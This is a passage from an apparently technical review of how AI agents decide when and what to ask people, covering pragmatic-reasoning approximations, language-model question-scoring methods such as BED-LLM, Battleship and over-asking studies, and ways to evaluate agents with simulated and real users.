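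One version draws patterns on a 7 by 7 grid, with 17,976 possible programs and 343 possible examples. A direct calculation would take more than 100 billion steps even for a single example. Listing in advance which programs fit which examples avoids most of these steps. A program puts one symbol in each square, so it fits only 49 of the 343 examples, and the agent can ignore the rest. In a study, 48 people recreated ten patterns with a literal agent and ten with a pragmatic one, and communicated more efficiently with the pragmatic agent. But the method still needs a complete list of programs, which is impossible for a realistic programming language.

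### Doing the reasoning in advance

Another way to save time when the agent speaks is to do the slow reasoning once, before anyone uses it. White, Mu and Goodman, in *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, train a neural network as a speaker by rewarding it when a simulated listener understands. The network learns to produce the kind of language that the recursion would lead to, without copying the recursion step by step. In simulations on two sets of communication games, it quickly produced effective and concise descriptions without any explicit reasoning about the listener. The drawbacks are that the agent inherits any flaws in the simulated listener and has no separate model of the listener that a designer could correct.

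*Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) replaces the full calculation with a single ranked list of programs. To build the list, the researchers run the exact model on many sets of examples, record how it ranks the programs that fit each set, and find the one overall ranking that agrees with those rankings as closely as possible. When a person gives new examples, a fast literal method finds programs that fit, and the agent picks the one highest on the list. This was orders of magnitude faster than the exact model and more accurate than a literal agent when communicating with people.

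With a single example, one list can replace reasoning about every possible message. An earlier paper of the same title, Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2023), specifies that the list exactly reproduces the order of the answers. In the case of the three trains, each step of the recursion multiplies a whole row or a whole column of the table by the same number. Multiplying a row can't change the order within it, and each train's column multiplier is the same for every word. So one ranking, A then B then C, gives the right choice for every word: "café" leads to A, "quiet" to B and "Wi-Fi" to C.

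With two examples, the list is only an approximation. In the row of cells, the runner-up depended on which cell the person mentioned first, so no fixed ranking can be right in both cases.

### The right order but the wrong probabilities

A ranking has no probabilities, and stopping the recursion at different depths gives different probabilities. This matters a great deal if the agent has to decide whether to ask, but not if it only needs to pick the most likely answer.

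Suppose the traveller says "quiet", booking the wrong train loses 10 units, and answering a question that settles the matter takes 1 unit of the traveller's effort. Every agent from depth 2 onwards would choose train B. The depth 2 agent calculates a 0.4 probability of being wrong, which is an expected loss of 4 units, so it asks. The agent that reasons to the limit is certain of B and doesn't ask. If the traveller is the kind of person the depth 2 agent imagines, asking is right, and not asking loses 3 more units on average. An agent with only the ranking can't compare the expected loss with the effort of answering. A designer could still use the ranking to find candidates quickly, then calculate probabilities for the first few.

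### Replacing parts of the model with a language model

All these methods need someone to list the possible messages and meanings. In their 2025 paper, Tsvilodub and colleagues had a language model supply parts of the question-answering model in which a bartender has no iced tea but offers iced coffee. They tried the language model in several roles:

- rating how useful each drink would be to someone who wanted another
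- judging whether a reply was true
- suggesting what the customer might want, what else they could have asked and what the bartender could say
- estimating how likely someone with a given goal would be to ask the question.

The rest of the calculation still used Bayes' rule. The researchers compared each version with people's answers to the 30 scenes described earlier, and most came close to the hand-built model. Two of the versions that relied most on the language model fitted best. One used it throughout the reasoning, and the other also had it estimate how likely each question was. A single prompt that described the whole chain of reasoning and left the language model to carry it out fitted less well, so the structure of the theory helped the fit.

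The language model was good at suggesting alternatives and turning goals into ratings, but weaker at judging whether a reply was true. The researchers also had to add "no alternatives" and "everything available" to the list of replies themselves. These tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, so the weaknesses may not apply to larger or newer ones. Using a language model saves the designer's labour more than it saves computing, since each rating or suggestion requires a call to the model.

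### Which predictions survive

An approximation's speed and accuracy don't determine whether it preserves the seven numbered predictions from the previous section. In the table below, "shown" means a study (possibly a simulation) found the behaviour or a close counterpart, "argued" means the behaviour follows from the theory, and "absent" means the theory implies the behaviour can't appear.

Several studies support stopping early, and each stopped at the level it needed. Habibian and colleagues' revealing questions support predictions 2 and 4, and Keurulainen and colleagues' simulated car buyer supports prediction 3. The closest evidence for prediction 5 is Hoegerman and colleagues' robot arm, which displayed its beliefs instead of asking. Only prediction 1 still holds for an agent that stops at level 2.

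The assistance-game methods of Malik and colleagues and of *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* fail to reproduce four of the predictions because their simulated people already know what the agent believes. The agent therefore never needs to reveal anything, even if it solves the game exactly. A fixed ranking fails to reproduce prediction 5 because it stays the same whatever the person has learned from the agent's question.

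| Prediction | Stopping early | Assistance-game methods | Optimal transport | Trained speaker | One example at a time | Fixed ranking | Language-model parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Questions follow the agent's belief | Shown | Argued | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| 2. A question changes what the person thinks the agent believes | Shown | Absent | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
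| 3. The person corrects a false belief | Shown | Shown | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| 4. The agent gives up information to reveal its belief | Shown | Absent | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| 5. The same answer means different things after different questions | Shown | Argued | Untested | Untested | Untested | Absent | Untested |
| 6. The same words can be a request or a remark | Argued | Absent | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
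| 7. An agent with something to convey asks the obvious | Argued | Absent | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

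## Asking with language models

In the train example, the agent chooses between a few questions about two fares and two seats. An agent built on a language model can ask anything, the traveller can reply in their own words, and θ can be a paragraph describing what they like. The usual five steps for choosing a question still work, but the model has to generate the candidate questions, the preferences the person might have, and the probabilities.

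In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin, Noah Goodman and Jacob Andreas proposed an early framework called GATE (generative active task elicitation), in which a model works out what someone wants through free-form conversation. In 2024, STaR-GATE trained models to ask clarifying questions. Researchers now mostly use simply prompting a model to ask as a baseline to beat with newer methods. Some leave the model unchanged and add a calculation that scores its questions, while others train it on examples that other models have written.

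### A design that scores its own questions

The agent in *BED-LLM* does the following on each turn:

1. The model writes a varied batch of hypotheses about θ. The agent drops duplicates and any that conflict with earlier answers, then gives the rest equal probability.
2. The model writes several multiple-choice questions.
3. For each question and each hypothesis, the agent tells the model to assume the hypothesis is true and reads off the probability it gives to each answer.
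4. The agent asks the question with the highest expected information gain.
5. When the person answers, the agent drops every hypothesis that made the answer too unlikely.

Suppose the model imagines four travellers and gives these probabilities that each would say "yes":

| Imagined traveller | "Do you have to arrive by a certain time?" | "Do you mind changing trains?" | "Are you bringing a bicycle?" |
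|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the cheapest fare | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Wants a cheap, direct train | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Has a noon meeting | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Has a noon meeting and heavy luggage | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| **Information gain (bits)** | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0 |

The agent asks about the arrival time. The bicycle question scores zero because all the imagined travellers are equally likely to have a bicycle. If the real traveller has one, the agent won't find out by this method until an imagined traveller happens to be a cyclist. *BED-LLM* reports that models tend to be heavily overconfident about a few hypotheses, even when prompted for a wide range, so the agent requests varied batches and removes duplicates.

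Removing duplicates also discards information about how common each preference is. If the model writes five descriptions of people who want the cheap fare and five of people who want the fast one, the agent gives "cheap" a probability of 0.5, even if four travellers in five want it. The expected loss from guessing the fare then comes out as 5 units instead of 2. An agent that used this probability to decide whether to ask would ask too often.

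The probabilities in the table are the answer model, and they are the language model's estimates of how each kind of traveller would reply. A real traveller with a noon meeting might say "no" because they consider noon late. The agent averages these probabilities to predict the answer, so any errors in them or gaps in the list of travellers affect the prediction.

The update can also go wrong. If the traveller says "yes", Bayes' rule leaves the first two hypotheses with a probability of 0.05 each. *BED-LLM* uses a cut-off instead. With a cut-off of 0.2, the agent discards both hypotheses, and they can't come back because it checks new hypotheses against all the earlier answers. With a cut-off of 0.05, the agent keeps all four with equal weight, so the answer has no effect unless newly written hypotheses shift the probabilities. The score in step 4 assumes that the agent will apply Bayes'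 rule, so the agent may choose a question for information that it then fails to use.

### Which parts of the design matter

*BED-LLM* tested the design on 20 Questions, a game in which the player has to identify a hidden animal, celebrity or object. Six language models each played 100 rounds of each kind, with a separate copy of the same model giving the answers. These are the average success rates over the 18 combinations:

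| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full design | 71% |
| Scores questions only by how unpredictable the answer is | 58% |
| Asks the model how likely each θ is after an answer, instead of how likely each answer is given θ | 42% |
| Lets the model pick the most informative question without a calculation | 39% |
| Simply prompts the model to ask good questions | 30% |
| Full design without checking hypotheses against earlier answers | 27% |

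The last version chose its questions by the same score as the full design but did slightly worse than plain prompting. Even when given the whole conversation, the models regularly generated hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers, and they did so more often as the conversation grew.

The third version makes a difference only because language models don't follow the rules of probability. If they did, either set of probabilities would determine the other. Since they don't, a designer has to decide which set to trust. *BED-LLM* recommends taking probabilities over whichever is simpler, the answers or θ. This is usually the answers, because a model can more easily assign sensible probabilities to "yes" and "no" than to every possible description of a person.

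A second test was closer to preference elicitation. The agent asked five questions about a person's taste in films, then recommended ten films. A language model stood in for the people, answering the questions and rating the recommendations on behalf of 200 written profiles. The full design again got higher ratings than plain prompting, but the advantage was smaller than in 20 Questions. A version that scored questions only by how unpredictable the answer was did no better than plain prompting.

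The models in these tests, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from 2024. A newer model may need less help.

### Replies in the person's own words

*BED-LLM* uses multiple-choice questions because it scores a question by summing over every possible answer, which isn't feasible for free text. Interpreting a free-text reply that the person has already given is easier. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) has a language model role-play as a person with each possible goal, and measures how likely the model would be to produce the reply. "I'd like something sweet" is more likely from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles. The agent updates its belief with Bayes' rule, but the model writes the next question without scoring it.

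The probability of a sentence depends on its style as well as its meaning. Suppose a reply has 20 words, and its brisk style alone makes a role-played business traveller 20 per cent more likely to use each one. The probabilities multiply, so the whole reply becomes about 38 times as likely (1.2^20). The agent could then conclude that a person wants the fast train just because they write briskly.

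To handle goals missing from the list, such as room for a bicycle, Ma and colleagues add an "Unspecified" goal, for which the model role-plays as a person without being told what they want. If "Unspecified" explains a reply better than any other goal on the list, the agent asks the model for new goals. In the example of the four imagined travellers, the reply "Is there room for my bike?" would probably trigger this step. The method detects the gap only after the person has mentioned the bicycle, so the agent still has to give them a chance to mention it.

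### Training a model to ask

*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to ask people about their taste in films. A larger model takes a full profile of someone's taste, sorts the details from general to specific, and writes a question about each one. The researchers then remove the details one at a time, starting with the most specific, until the profile is empty. They train the smaller model on the resulting incomplete profiles, each paired with the question that would restore the detail just removed.

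The trained model's questions start with genre and period, move on to directors and visual style, and end with details such as special effects. This order suits cases like the pushchair, where one answer determines whether another question is worth asking.

The researchers tested the model by letting it ask a simulated person up to ten questions, then comparing the profile it built with the true one. Training raised its score from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE, which measures shared wording on a scale from 0 to 1, and from 0.28 to 0.49 on BLEU, a similar measure. But both scores depend on how much of the whole profile the model recovers, whether or not a detail would change a recommendation. In the train example, the seat would count as much as the fare. Every training example ends in a question, so the model never learns when to stop asking. In the test, the conversation could end early only when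 the profile matched the true one, which an agent couldn't check with a real person.

Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, train a model to decide whether to ask a clarifying question. They give the same request to several language models and group the answers by meaning. If the answers fall into different groups, the request is probably ambiguous. They measure the disagreement as entropy, and if it exceeds 0.45, they mark the request as needing a question. With five models, one differing answer is enough to exceed this threshold, since a four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.72 bits (0.50 with natural logarithms). To choose the question, they simulate an answer to each candidate question, have the models respond to the request again, and keep the question that reduces disagreement most. They do all of this before deployment, and the finished agent is a single model that either answers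 or asks.

Disagreement between models is an imperfect measure of uncertainty about the person. In the train example, every model might sensibly book the cheap fare, which 80 per cent of travellers want, while some pick a window seat and others an aisle. The agent would then ask about the seat and guess the fare, which is the worst option when each question takes 1 unit of effort. Yang and colleagues recognise that models can agree while essential information is missing, so they use a second model to check whether the request is complete, and a third to decide when that check conflicts with the signal from model disagreement. The method saves money by not using human labels, but this means no person has judged which questions were worth answering.

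### People and models at Battleship

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison of how people and language models ask questions. It uses a version of Battleship in which two players work together. The captain has to find ships hidden on an 8 by 8 grid and can take up to 40 shots and ask up to 15 questions. The partner sees the whole board but can answer only "yes" or "no". Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs, and language models then played as captain on the same 18 boards.

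Pairs who asked more questions tended to aim better (a correlation of 0.68). Among the models, GPT-5 asked about eight questions per game, as people did, and saved some for later. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model, used nearly all 15 questions allowed, and Llama tended to ask them at the start. The agent could already have worked out the answers to 14.6 per cent of GPT-4o's questions and 18.5 per cent of Llama's. People and GPT-5 rarely asked such questions.

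The researchers then added calculations to the models. The first wrote each question as a short computer program, ran it on many boards that fitted the evidence and chose the question with the highest information gain. This nearly eliminated the redundant questions, which fell to 1.2 per cent for GPT-4o and 0.2 per cent for Llama. Two further calculations chose the best shot given all the answers and decided whether to ask or shoot. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine how many shots hit with how much of the ships the captain found:

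| | Model alone | Better questions only | All three calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | about 0.47 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | No significant gain | Not tested |

Asking better questions hardly helped the weaker models because they didn't use the answers to choose better shots. With all three calculations, Llama beat people on the same boards about 82 per cent of the time and beat GPT-5 67 per cent of the time. It cost roughly 1 per cent as much to run as GPT-5.

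These results don't transfer directly to preferences. A program can check whether a ship crosses row C on any imagined board, so the agent gets its probabilities by counting the boards where one does. A booking agent has to rely on a model's guess about whether a traveller minds changing trains, because no program can work that out.

### Asking when the answer can't matter

Newer models seem more likely to ask too much than too little, at least on problems with a clear right answer. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested this with puzzles about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching pairs. The model had to do one of three things:

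- Act, if one choice is acceptable whatever the missing information turns out to be.
- Ask, if the right choice depends on the missing information.
- Relax a requirement, if no choice can meet them all.

Suppose a group choosing an apartment hasn't said which of two features matters more. If the same apartment is best either way, the agent should choose it without asking. If no apartment meets both the budget and the commute limit, more questions about preferences won't help, and the agent should propose the smallest permitted change to the limits.

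The 4,320 tasks came in matched pairs, in which the same kind of information was missing but only one task required the model to ask or relax. An agent that always asked would therefore get half of each pair wrong. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6 per cent of tasks, but was right on both halves of only 85.6 per cent of pairs. Dividing the errors by the 2,160 tasks of each type shows where it and Claude 5 Sonnet went wrong:

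| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude 5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong when it should have acted | 14.0% | 21.7% |
| Wrong when it should have asked or relaxed | 0.8% | 3.8% |

The wording of the instructions caused part of the problem. In another set of 540 pairs, Astra got both halves right in 76.7 per cent of pairs with the original instructions, and in 98.3 per cent when the instructions stated exactly what each kind of response had to contain. A designer should therefore try several prompts before concluding that a model asks too much.

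The benchmark also sets a stricter standard than most people would want, requiring a question whenever no single choice is acceptable in every case, however unlikely or unimportant the difference. By that standard, an agent should ask the traveller about the seat as well as the fare. Under the value-based rule of Dong and colleagues, the agent would skip the seat question.

### What a model considers worth knowing

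Some agents let the language model decide what to ask and when to stop. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), the model asks about things like drinks and snacks until it decides it has heard enough, then writes a numbered list of rules about the person. The designer sets only a maximum number of questions.

The choice of model can change what the agent asks. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* gave 11 openly available models 142 short arguments and asked whether each was worth pursuing for each of 71 topics. For most pairs of models, the scores correlated at only 0.2 to 0.6. One argument was that a multi-party system could make it harder to pass policies. All 11 models considered it worth pursuing for a discussion of multi-party systems, but for a discussion of collectivism, three gave it a probability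 of at least 0.97 and three others put it at or near zero.

The differences were largest where the link was indirect, which is also where a good interviewer might learn something unexpected. The models were fairly small (3 to 72 billion parameters) and judged arguments rather than facts about a person. Still, a designer who replaces an agent's model should retest its questions.

### Telling three faults apart

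An agent that makes a wrong booking may have failed to ask, asked the wrong question or ignored the reply. A designer can tell which by changing one part of the conversation at a time.

| Fault | How it shows | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Not asking when it matters | The agent confidently books the wrong train | Use matched requests in which the missing detail changes the best booking in only one |
| Asking what it already knows | The person repeats themselves | Count the questions that the earlier conversation already answers |
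| Asking well but ignoring the answer | The questions are good but the bookings are no better | Change one important answer and see whether the booking changes |

The second fault, repeating questions, differs from asking for new information that can't affect the decision, as Astra sometimes did. Better memory can fix repetition, but the agent needs a better decision rule to avoid irrelevant questions. Montazeralghaem and colleagues found that their models repeated themselves less when the record included each question as well as its answer, since a bare "yes" doesn't show what the person agreed to. Recording the questions improved the trained model's results but made the untrained model's worse, because the untrained model's new questions weren't useful either.

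A designer can also test for the third fault by keeping the agent's questions and letting a separate calculation make the decision, as Grand and colleagues did. If the results improve sharply, the agent was making poor use of the answers. Current models may use them better. When Li and colleagues gave Astra feedback after a valid question or proposal, it completed 99 per cent of 540 tasks that required one.

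### How far simulated people can stand in for real ones

Most of these tests use language models to simulate the people answering. This costs little and gives the designer a known θ to compare with the agent's conclusions, but the results depend on the simulator. Montazeralghaem and colleagues got higher scores from the same questioning model when they replaced a general-purpose simulator with one they had trained on their own data. The general-purpose simulator more often failed to find an answer that was in the profile. The researchers recorded these failures as "no preference", which treats someone who hasn't answered as someone who doesn't care.

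Grand and colleagues compared models with people more directly by having 15 models answer 931 questions that people had asked during real games. People had answered 92.5 per cent of the questions correctly, while the models' accuracy ranged from 52.5 to 92.8 per cent. Some questions depended on earlier conversation, such as "Is it longer than 3 tiles?" People were almost as accurate on these as on the others (91.9 against 92.8 per cent), but GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 72.8 to 60.4 per cent. Using a weak model to simulate the person answering can therefore make a clear follow-up question look like a bad one.

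*BED-LLM* found that its advantage didn't depend on using the same model to ask and answer. In the film test, the advantage was clearest when the two models came from different families. But two language models may still resemble each other more than either resembles a person. Milli and Dragan's experiment shows the risk of testing with simulated people. Taking people literally worked slightly better with real teachers, but not with simulated ones.

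A simulated person with a written profile also knows what they want, while a real person who has never taken a sleeper train may not know whether they would like one. Simulated people don't get tired of questions or stop checking the agent's work unless the designer programs them to. Designers can therefore use simulations to find where an agent repeats questions or ignores answers, but they need real people to measure effort and trust.

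### Measuring the result with people

Researchers should mainly measure how good the final decision is for the person. If they assign the preferences, they can calculate the loss from a wrong booking and add the burden of the questions. They should also include people with their own preferences, who can compare bookings without knowing which agent made them.

Satisfaction is a poor measure of how well an assistant's questions work. In Zheng and colleagues' study, people who had answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant than those who had not (5.3 out of 7, against 4.9), but they also accepted more faulty recommendations. The recommendations did suit their tastes better, since they asked for a change of that kind in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 19 per cent for the others.

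The number of questions doesn't measure effort, because one open question can take more thought than three simple ones. Designers should record how long people spend answering and ask them how hard it was. But total time can mislead. After answering questions, participants in Zheng and colleagues' study reviewed each recommendation faster and spent about 21 seconds less deciding what to do with it, partly because they checked less carefully.

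Researchers can measure whether people check what they are shown by planting mistakes and seeing whether people correct them. The mistakes have to be noticeable. In a pilot with 21 people, six caught a recommendation that broke a stated requirement, but only one caught a factual error. Asking people afterwards what they noticed isn't enough, because in the main study they left the faulty part unchanged in 24 per cent of the cases where they later said they had spotted the problem.

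The last measure is whether the person has an accurate picture of the agent. Of these language-model studies, Zheng and colleagues' comes closest to testing what people infer from a model's questions. People felt better understood after answering the questions, but the study didn't measure what they thought the assistant knew. The assistant also built its recommendations from paragraphs that language models had generated before the study, so it had no beliefs that people could be right or wrong about.

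A designer could adapt, for an agent that books train tickets, the test in which Habibian and colleagues secretly stopped a robot from learning which cup to pick up. The agent would ask a traveller about the fare and the seat, but the designer would delete one answer before the agent could use it. Before seeing the booking, the traveller would say which train and seat they expected and how sure they were. Comparing those predictions with the booking would show whether the agent's questions and replies had revealed or hidden what it failed to learn.
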